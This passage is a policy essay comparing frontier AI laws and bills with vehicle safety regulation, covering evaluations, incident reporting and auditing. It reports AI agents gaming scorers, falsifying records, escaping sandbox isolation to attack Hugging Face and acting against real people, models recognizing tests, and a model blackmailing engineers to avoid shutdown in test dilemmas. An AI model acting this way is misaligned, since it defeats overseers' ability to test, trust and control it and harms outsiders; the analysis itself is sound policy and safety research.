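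The AI Act also requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. Makers must build these systems so that the person in charge can understand their limits, disregard their output and interrupt them with a stop button or similar control. NHTSA's 1995 rule on antilock brakes also defined a device by its functions, but it added a braking test for truck tractors. The AI Act has no test of whether the person in charge would notice a mistake in time. For most kinds of high-risk system, makers assess their own compliance before sale, an approach close to American self-certification.

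California's SB 243, passed in 2025, covers companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or partner. If a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, the operator must say that it is a machine. At least every three hours, the operator must also remind users it knows to be minors to take a break. The reminder is a design mandate as exact as the rule that a seat-belt chime last four to eight seconds. The operator must also have a protocol for dealing with talk of suicide, including referral to a crisis service, but it writes most of that protocol itself. People harmed by a violation can sue, so enforcement does not depend on a state inspector finding it.

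### Plans that developers write for themselves

California first tried a stricter approach to frontier models with SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have prohibited developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. After the controversy over the bill, state legislators focused more on transparency and less on liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute.

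California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. Its main provisions require developers to publish risk assessments and report incidents, and bar them from punishing whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). Large developers must also write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law's definition of such a risk, quoted in The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*, includes serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage. But each developer decides which test results would show that a model was getting close to causing harm on that scale. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but not for writing a lenient one and following it.

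New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. The version that the legislature passed in June also prohibited the release of a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated an amendment that removed this prohibition and became law in March 2026. The amendment brought New York "neatly into alignment with California", according to *The new frontier*, an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026), in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, call the remaining differences minor but meaningful. Both states had considered a limit on risk but enacted a duty to plan instead.

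Illinois's SB 315, signed on July 6, 2026, also requires developers to have an independent third party audit their safety practices. No other American jurisdiction required this, according to *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (Dunne, 2026). KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three laws could become a national standard in practice. That seems plausible, since a company that sells one model everywhere has little reason to write three plans for it. KPMG also warns that the federal government may challenge the state laws.

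The EU similarly requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. CIO Dive reports that OpenAI wrote a single framework to satisfy both California's law and the EU code.

Under the European code, each developer sets its own limit on risk. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a template for these frameworks with a section called "risk acceptance determination", the step at which a company decides whether the remaining risk is low enough. Under the code, a developer that finds the risk unacceptable should not go ahead. A carmaker under such a rule would crash-test its car and compare the dummy's sensor readings with an injury limit it had chosen itself.

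Most of these duties were already industry practice. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on these published frameworks and cites further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. As with stability control, lawmakers have mainly required what leading companies were already doing. One difference is that NHTSA could measure the effects of stability control before requiring it.

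### Required results

China has the clearest example of a test with a pass mark. A 2024 technical document from its cybersecurity standards committee covers generative AI services for the public. The provider samples at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The last limit serves the same purpose as the steel plate in NHTSA's automatic braking test, because without it a model could pass by refusing everything. The test covers forbidden content, much of it political, and does not measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon or could escape its developer's control.

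The AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the Act itself gives no figure.

In the United States, federal review before release is voluntary under Executive Order 14409 (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). But in June 2026 the government effectively restricted the deployment of Anthropic's Mythos-class models and asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* calls this a de facto licensing scheme. Developers whose models are held back this way have no legal limit to test them against. In its letter, Schiff's office asks for a statute so that companies and their customers can "understand the rules of the road".

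### The FRONTIER Act

The main bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), combines a duty to plan with a level of risk. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in the House on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that it was referred to two committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that no AI bill had reached the House floor by mid-September.

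The duties in the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, grow with the size of the company. Anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations must publish a report on it by the time of release. A large developer must also write a framework, follow it and hire an auditor every year to check whether it did so. A new official in the Department of Commerce, the Under Secretary for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for these frameworks within 180 days and review them annually. A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, must also hire a verifier licensed by the Under Secretary to check whether the framework is good enough.

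A developer meets the verifier's standard, "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", if the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model is expected to produce benefits worth $100 billion and might cause a disaster costing $5 trillion. A verifier who compares expected values would accept the model only if they put the chance of disaster below 2 percent, so two verifiers with estimates of 1 percent and 4 percent would reach opposite decisions.

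This standard differs from every vehicle injury limit in two ways. It allows a more useful model to carry more risk, whereas a car's head injury limit does not rise with its usefulness. The bill also sets no method of measurement, so each license applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary decides whether they are adequate. The Sixth Circuit rejected NHTSA's airbag test in 1972 because two laboratories could test identical cars and get different results. The Safety Act's requirement that standards be objective does not apply to AI, but a developer whose verifier was stricter than a rival's would have much the same complaint.

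If the verifier finds a weakness, it recommends corrections. The developer has 14 days to reply with its plans, and the verifier then has seven days to judge them. The Under Secretary receives the result. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted copy of the verifier's report. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to hire a verifier, give it access or answer its findings. It lists no fine for falling short of the acceptable level, though the Under Secretary's regulations could make corrections compulsory in some circumstances.

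The Under Secretary must revoke a verifier's license if models it verified turn out to fall short, unless the verifier had spotted the problem and the developer failed to carry out an adequate remedy. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict even though developers choose and hire them. But the bill protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, so losing the license would be the main penalty for careless work.

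The government may stop a model only because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A verifier that finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. According to the sponsors' summary, the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary may then suspend development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary judgment, and for 90 days, renewable, on a full written finding. If the developer asks for a hearing, the Secretary must justify the order. Violations carry penalties of up to $10 million a day. No federal official could restrict a model on these grounds in any other way.

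The FRONTIER Act therefore works more like recall law than like European type approval. A verifier reports at least every six months, but a developer does not need the verifier's consent to release a model. An earlier draft from June had no federal veto, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Representative Suhas Subramanyam, one of the sponsors, wants to add a requirement about containing models during testing. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, traces the idea to the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. The amendment could add a required safeguard to a bill that otherwise leaves safeguards to the developer's plan.

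### Senator Cantwell's framework

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published six principles on October 7, 2026. They come closest to a performance standard with approval before sale. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal measurement agency, would write "clear, transparent, measurable, risk-based standards" covering cyberattacks, weapons, loss of human control, and models that improve themselves or escape from test environments (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026). Developers could not release a covered model until an independent audit confirmed that it met the standards.

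Under Sen. Maria Cantwell's framework, the government and outside experts would both test models before and after release. A committee aide told Roll Call (*Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026) that testing for biological or nuclear weapons risks might require national security expertise, while an outside group might be better at testing whether agents deceive their operators. The framework has no bill text yet, and the aide said that enforcement was still to be negotiated and could include civil or criminal penalties.

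Under Cantwell's framework, a model that failed its evaluation would stay off the market, a simpler consequence than any in the FRONTIER Act. But NIST would have the hardest task, which is to turn phrases such as "potential for loss of human control" into something measurable. A standard as vague as the crash-test dummy specification could either block every covered model or leave auditors to improvise.

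### Anthropic's draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that the AI company Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The bill builds on a framework that Anthropic (2026) released in June, which calls for developers to test models against four categories of risk and publish a risk report at least every six months. Under the draft, independent evaluators would also periodically assess each developer and its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

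Nobody in government would set the criteria. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the Commerce Department could never issue standards for them or define a safe model. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. The FRONTIER Act tries to prevent this by licensing verifiers and allowing the licenses of lax ones to be revoked.

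Anthropic's draft AI bill would give an evaluator that found an imminent risk 72 hours to report it, as under the FRONTIER Act. But the Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal judge in Washington before it could block the model. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026) reports that the model would have to pose a risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The judge would owe no deference to the department or the evaluator, and would have to weigh how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

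Requiring the government to go to court first has some merit, since it had restricted Anthropic's own models that June without a statute. The FRONTIER Act addresses the same danger by putting time limits on orders and making the Secretary defend them afterwards. The two bills differ over who bears the risk while a case is pending. Carmakers can also make the government prove its case for a recall in court, but a defective car rarely threatens 50 people at once.

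Hashim strongly criticizes Anthropic's draft but considers its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research better than the FRONTIER Act's. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company has promised changes. Its head of federal affairs called the draft's wording on overriding state laws "not precise enough". Both the draft and the FRONTIER Act would override the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois.

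| Rule | What it requires | Who sets the criteria | Who tests or checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, marking of content | Safeguard | The Act, in general terms | The provider, then public authorities | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| China, labels on content | Safeguard | Regulators, in detail | The provider and online platforms | Penalties from regulators |
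| EU AI Act, human oversight | Safeguard | The Act, by function | Usually the provider | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| California SB 243, companion chatbots | Safeguards and a protocol | The statute; the operator for much of the protocol | Courts, after a complaint | Lawsuit by the person harmed |
| California SB 53, New York RAISE Act, Illinois SB 315 | Procedure | The developer, in its own framework | The developer; in Illinois also an independent auditor | State action, such as a fine in California |
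| EU code of practice | Procedure, with a limit on risk | The developer | The developer; EU officials review its documents | Fine if the developer has breached the AI Act |
| China, test questions for public services | Result | A standards committee | The provider | Regulators can refuse registration |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Procedure, judged against a level of risk | Under Secretary and licensed verifiers | Licensed verifiers, for very large developers | Recommended corrections; emergency order if the risk is imminent |
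| Cantwell framework (proposed) | Result | NIST | Government and independent experts | No release; other penalties undecided |
| Anthropic draft (proposed) | Procedure and evaluation | No agency; evaluators use their own methods | Registered evaluators | Commerce Department may ask a court to block the model |

### How much to leave to the developer

The best-known argument for starting with loose requirements is *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024). It compares principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", with specific rules, such as a duty to evaluate models by a set protocol. Rules are easier to enforce and specify exactly what a developer must do, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking. Principles adapt better and suit a regulator that does not yet know which behavior would reduce the risk. The paper recommends starting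 with principles and moving towards rules as knowledge improves, though it accepts that some requirements could be specific from the start.

Schuett and colleagues attach two conditions to their proposal. Regulators and outside parties must closely watch how developers apply the principles, and governments must urgently build up their own expertise. The argument also depends on seven stated assumptions, including that risks are poorly understood and changing fast, that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, and that developers' incentives conflict with the public interest. They concede that if readers reject these assumptions, a more rule-heavy approach may be better.

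The proposal's most doubtful assumption is that regulators with limited expertise and information can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules. NHTSA's record gives some support to the idea that detailed rules are hard to write, since the agency struggled for years to write a test for antilock brakes. But judging a company's plan also takes skill. So far, American states have adopted the flexible part of the proposal faster than the close oversight it calls for, and only Illinois requires an outside audit.

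Cary Coglianese, a scholar of performance standards, takes a similar position with Colton Crum in *Leashes, Not Guardrails* (2025). They argue that AI is too varied and changes too quickly for fixed barriers, and that lawmakers should use management-based rules instead. A dog on a leash can explore only while someone holds the other end, so their case, like that of Schuett and colleagues, depends on the oversight that accompanies the plan. Their case is stronger for frontier models, whose uses nobody can list in advance, than for labels on synthetic photographs, where a government can specify what it wants.

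California's SB 53 is also meant to produce evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, says that early rules may entrench bad policy and late ones may leave people exposed. It proposes trusting companies to design and disclose their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to verify it. One member of the writing group has since joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI, but the report says California still needs stronger outside evaluation, fuller incident reports and a way to deal with models that automate AI research.

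The statute leaves important choices open. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues single out which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The level of detail matters most for a law of this type. A company can hardly break a vague framework, but if California demands great detail, companies may promise less because the state can enforce every added promise against them.

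Critics of self-written plans think the states have left developers too much freedom. ARI (2026) argues that a company that decides for itself what counts as safe is not meeting any standard. The group wants federal minimum standards and government examiners who test models and judge whether a developer's framework is adequate and whether the developer follows it. It says private verifiers could help, but only the government could impose binding consequences. *Check Before Launch*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, goes further and calls for a mandatory, independent judgment before every launch on whether the model is safe to release. It also warns that politicized decisions could let more dangerous models through.

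The two camps agree more than their slogans suggest. Schuett and colleagues want close supervision of developers, and ARI would still have developers write frameworks. They differ mainly over how soon a public body should decide what is safe enough. Third Way's question and the FRONTIER Act's balance of benefits and risks both still require someone to decide what counts as safe. ARI seems to expect written standards to fall behind, since its blueprint gives the government emergency power to act when an imminent threat "outruns the standards in force".

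## Which lessons from vehicles hold for AI

Most of these proposals rely on evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do or tends to do, much as vehicle law relies on crash tests. A car's frame crumples the same way in a laboratory as on a highway at the same speed and angle. But an AI model can respond to signs that it is being tested, so its behavior in a test may be a poor guide to its behavior in use.

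### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to recognize the emissions test, but language models can learn to recognize tests during training without anyone designing them to. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured this ability in 12 models in *EvalDetectBench*. They collected 746 records of conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. Their score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all scored higher than their predecessors. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* examined the internal activity of 15 models and found that recognition also increased steadily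 with model size.

Li and colleagues measured what models can do when asked, but nobody asks them in an ordinary evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* describes a method that translates a model's internal activity into readable text. The method found signs that Anthropic's model Claude suspected it was being tested on 26 percent of the problems in a popular coding benchmark. In a test of whether Claude would delete important files or do similar damage, the method found such signs 16 percent of the time, although Claude never mentioned the suspicion. In real conversations the figure was below 1 percent. The translation may be wrong in particular cases, but if the method reported suspicion indiscriminately, it would have done so in the real conversations too.

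The evidence is mixed on how models change their behavior when they recognize a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, reports that models misbehaved covertly more often when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less often when researchers added it. Volkswagen's cars similarly polluted less in the laboratory than on the road. But *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply with a harmful request more readily in a test if the consequences seem unreal.

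A larger comparison, *Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models*, found little effect either way. It covers eight models with downloadable weights and four sets of 500 questions, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics. Answers differed by at most 3.7 percentage points between runs in which a model's reasoning mentioned a possible test and runs in which it did not. Inserting a sentence about being tested a third of the way through the reasoning changed almost nothing, though inserting it at the very start moved political answers 11.3 points towards neutrality. The researchers suspect that models usually settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards.

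That result is only partly reassuring. The models rarely behaved badly on these questions, which left little room for awareness to improve them, and the study could detect only the suspicions that a model expressed. Models' ability to recognize tests is well established, but its effect seems to depend on the model and the task. Volkswagen's laboratory results erred in one direction, so a regulator who knew the size of the error could have corrected for it. No fixed safety margin can do the same for an AI evaluation, because it may err in either direction.

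The ban on defeat devices, the legal remedy for Volkswagen's trick, also works poorly for AI because it applies to a feature that the maker installs. Li and colleagues cite a finding that, during training meant only to improve its abilities, OpenAI's model o3 started reasoning about how it was being assessed. OpenAI could have certified honestly that nobody had built a defeat device.

Researchers caught Volkswagen by measuring cars in ordinary traffic, and AI evaluators have tried something similar by taking a real conversation, deleting the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. When Li and colleagues checked this method, the style of the model that had written the rest of the conversation still affected whether other models judged the conversation to be a test. Replacing as many as nine messages did not remove the effect. For the most serious risks, there may be no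 real conversations to use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, observes that many of these risks arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet perform. A capable model given such a task could reasonably suspect a test, however realistic the details were.

Another approach is to alter the model during the test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. They adjusted its internal activity until it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An outside evaluator could do this only if the developer gave it access to the model's internals. The same paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize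 the evaluation.

*The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes a milder response of narrowing the claim. If a model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, the developer may claim only what the evidence supports, such as good behavior under recognizable test conditions. This would make safety reports more accurate, but it would be less help to an official deciding on a release, who needs to know how the model will behave with the public.

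### Training for the test and attacking the scorer

Carmakers who strengthened only the driver's side did well in a small-overlap test that covered only that side. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) deliberately did something similar with an AI model. Their evaluation places Claude in fictional dilemmas where it can pursue a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. An older model, Claude Sonnet 4, took the unethical option 22 percent of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining similar temptations reduced the rate to 15 percent. When the examples also explained why the AI declined, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

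But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehavior on automated audits that covered other situations. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Training Claude to advise people who faced their own ethical dilemmas worked better. The model reached the same score on the original test with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and it also did better on the audits.

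A regulator who saw only the original test score could not have told the two models apart. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) had the same problem with small SUVs until it crashed them on the passenger's side. For AI, the equivalent remedy is to keep some tests that developers have not trained on. The comparison is limited because IIHS had a physical reason to check the other side of the car, while an evaluator has no comparable way to identify the situations in which a model might behave differently. The evidence about AI also comes from the developer, Anthropic, working with its own older models. However, Anthropic had little to gain by reporting that a training method it had used on two released models was a weak fix.

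Keeping a test secret is harder when the product can investigate it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face in July. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which each had to break into a program through a specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some had received tasks that were unintentionally impossible. Within hours of setting up an unauthorized message board, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task.

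The agents believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had not used the intended flaw. OpenAI had not set up such a check, but hundreds of agents looked for ways to fool the scorer or tamper with the records instead of simply submitting the flags. METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort and was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers.

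Volkswagen's engineers could read the emissions test in a public document, but the agents in ExploitGym tried to discover an unpublished scoring method while the test was running, and some also falsified evidence. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated contained commands other than the ones the agent appeared to run, though only on a small scale. Daihatsu's staff also falsified crash-test records, but a car cannot falsify the records of its own test, as some of these agents did. METR's account is incomplete because it covered only some of the activity and relied heavily on AI tools to read very long records.

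This was an extreme case of a common behavior. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined sometimes broke the rules of cybersecurity tests, for example by searching the internet for solutions. When the institute asked them afterwards, the models called their behavior wrong less than half the time. More capable models did not cheat more often, which the institute takes as a sign that training methods matter more than ability. If so, developers can reduce cheating, and lawmakers could reasonably expect them to.

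Unlike NHTSA's crash tests, AI tests can hurt people outside the laboratory. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of the institute's tests took sustained action against real people, using internet access provided to make the test realistic. The institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity evaluations and resumed most of its testing about two months later. A law that requires dangerous-capability tests therefore also needs rules for conducting them safely.

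### What 3,000 clean trials can prove

Even an honest test of a model that behaves normally proves less than it may seem to. Suppose an evaluator gives a model 3,000 independent trials and sees no failures. If the model fails with probability *p* each time, the chance of that result is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The calculation used for robotaxi miles then gives the highest failure rate compatible with that result at 95 percent confidence:

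$$(1-p)^{3000}=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/3000}\approx 0.001$$

The evaluator can therefore say that the failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent. At 0.1 percent, 10 million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The true number could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. Whether this result is good enough depends on the kind of failure. A company might accept 10,000 rude replies, but even one complete set of instructions for a biological weapon could be intolerable.

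More trials help, and software trials are much easier to repeat than crash tests. An evaluator would need about 30 million trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that a model would fail on average no more than once in 10 million uses. That may be feasible when a computer can grade the answers, but not when an expert has to grade each one.

The trials also have to be independent. An evaluator might write 30 scenarios and reword each of them 100 times. If the model handles every version of a scenario the same way, the 3,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 30, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.1 percent to about 9.5 percent. Ten million uses could then produce up to about 950,000 failures.

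Crash tests need very few trials because two cars of the same model are nearly identical, and a crash at 30 mph is good evidence about one at 29. But a slight change of wording can change a language model's answer, so one success is weak evidence about similar requests.

Misuse also makes the average failure rate a poor guide. Drivers don't search for the angle at which their car protects them worst, but people who want a model's help with a crime can keep trying until something works. If each attempt independently has a 0.1 percent chance of success, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once, and can then share the method. For deliberate misuse, the time a skilled attacker needs to succeed is a more informative measure.

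### Safeguards mature enough to name

Vehicle rules that required a specific device worked best when the device was mature, cheap and effective without the user's cooperation. Few AI safeguards meet all three conditions. Misuse filters, which block dangerous requests and answers, are improving quickly. A universal jailbreak is a general way around a model's safety rules. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time expert testers needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models. The testers could still bypass every system's safeguards in some way.

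A law could sensibly require a filter and regular attempts to break it. Specifying how the filter must work would be unwise, because attackers can learn to get around a fixed design. The high brake light became less effective over time even though no driver was trying to defeat it.

Oversight of a model's visible reasoning could become outdated even faster. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that visible reasoning is becoming a less dependable basis for catching misbehavior. The sealed-beam headlamp still worked when better lamps arrived, but a law that required a specific oversight method could leave companies complying after the method had stopped working.

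Containment is a better candidate for a legal requirement. Security engineers have long known how to isolate computers, and an inspector can check whether an agent has internet access. After its own incident, UK AISI tightened internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran and reconsidered how it designed them.

The Hugging Face attack shows why even this rule would need a test as well as an equipment requirement, like the rule for stability control. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, and each worked in its own sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. But they could all install software from the same internal store, and they discovered they could leave messages there using only the permissions needed to install it. An inspector with a checklist might have found every sandbox in place and missed this gap, which a skilled team trying to pass a message between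 two sandboxes would have had a better chance of finding.

Records that an agent cannot alter are another good candidate for a mandate. METR's evidence of falsified commands shows the need for them. A law could state the purpose of the records without specifying the software, much as the 1983 headlamp rule standardized the bulb but left the shape of the lamp open.

### Counting AI incidents

NHTSA's census of fatal crashes is close to complete, because police record a death on the road whether or not a carmaker notices it. Researchers can also compare the deaths with miles driven or with other crashes. AI incident reporting has neither advantage. AI incidents may come to light only if the developer or the victim notices them. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of its agents' attack while it was happening.

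METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) arranges known incidents by how far an agent knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it did to hide this. Such a collection helps researchers see what kinds of misbehavior occur, but calculating a rate also requires counting the runs in which nothing went wrong. A simple count of incidents may even mislead, because a company that monitors its agents closely will find more incidents than a careless one and so look worse.

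Better reporting would still help. In The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR asks companies to log these incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the findings. NHTSA's investigations of individual airbag deaths set a good precedent by revealing a danger to children that the total number of lives saved would have hidden. Investigating a few AI incidents well could likewise reveal a cause before there are enough cases for statistics.

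The law needs to require incident reports, because companies have reasons not to disclose their failures. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues expect that many governments will want to know when a model causes serious harm within their borders, and that incidents will become more frequent as models improve. For common harms, a regulator could eventually compare incident rates before and after a new safeguard is introduced, as NHTSA did for stability control.

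Catastrophes are different because they are too rare to count. A technology with a 2 percent chance of causing one each year has about a two-in-three chance of going 20 years without one, so an agency that judged it by its record would probably conclude that it was safe. Even if the technology did not change, those 20 years would rule out only an annual risk above about 14 percent. AI developers replace their models within months, so each model's record would be much shorter.

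Kahane could estimate the effect of stability control only because there had been hundreds of fatal rollovers to compare. Waiting for similar data on AI disasters would mean waiting for several catastrophes to happen, which nobody would accept for the sake of a good estimate.

Regulators can count smaller events instead, such as escapes from a test environment. These give earlier warning, but their connection to a catastrophe is uncertain. A developer might stop the common escapes and miss the one that leads to a catastrophe.

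### The best case for each kind of rule

Supporters of requiring specific safeguards can point out that a rule based on a test has every weakness of the test. If models can detect evaluations and tamper with their scoring, it may be safer to require a safeguard that an inspector can see. The history of truck brakes supports this view, since NHTSA lost in court over the stopping distances it set but won after it required antilock brakes by name.

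Winter (2026) makes a similar case for AI in *Suspicious Minds*, arguing that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize the system. A company under competitive pressure might give up a useful form of oversight to get a better product, and a legal requirement could prevent that. But antilock brakes were already reliable when NHTSA specified them. Most AI safeguards are less proven and, unlike brakes on a wet road, face attackers who adapt to them. An inspector may also confirm that a safeguard is in place but miss that software has weakened it, as happened with Volkswagen's pollution controls.

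The case for performance tests is that even an imperfect one can save many lives. The steering standards saved many lives even though real crashes often loaded the column at a different angle from the test. A required evaluation would also let people outside the company see when an AI model performed badly, before the public had to find out.

The evidence that the steering standards worked came from crashes on the road. There is no comparable evidence that a given score on an AI safety evaluation means fewer harms in use, and Kutasov and colleagues have shown that a score can improve without any wider improvement in behavior. A pass mark written into law today would therefore be largely a guess. Evaluations are more reliable for revealing a dangerous ability than for ruling one out, because a model that fails to break into a test network may have lacked the right tools or deliberately underperformed.

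Required procedures checked by outside auditors suit a hazard that nobody can yet test for well, which is why Schuett and colleagues would start with principles and close oversight. The closest precedent is automated driving, where international regulators required a safety case as well as tests. Daihatsu's falsified tests show why someone outside the company should check the work.

Outside auditors need more independence than they now have. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack was unusually thorough, and its staff took no payment, though they accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. But three researchers had six days on OpenAI's premises, OpenAI chose the period they could examine, and it could remove non-public information from their report. METR also disclosed that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some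 drafting and editing decisions, although it stood by its conclusions. NHTSA, by contrast, can buy a car from a dealer and test it without an invitation from the manufacturer. The argument for auditors is much stronger if the law lets them enter companies' premises without an invitation and publish freely.

The comparison with automated driving also fails after release. If a carmaker's safety case overlooks a common hazard, crashes will soon reveal the mistake. A plan for preventing an AI catastrophe can be wrong for years without anything happening to reveal it, so an auditor who approves a bad plan may not find out until the catastrophe happens.
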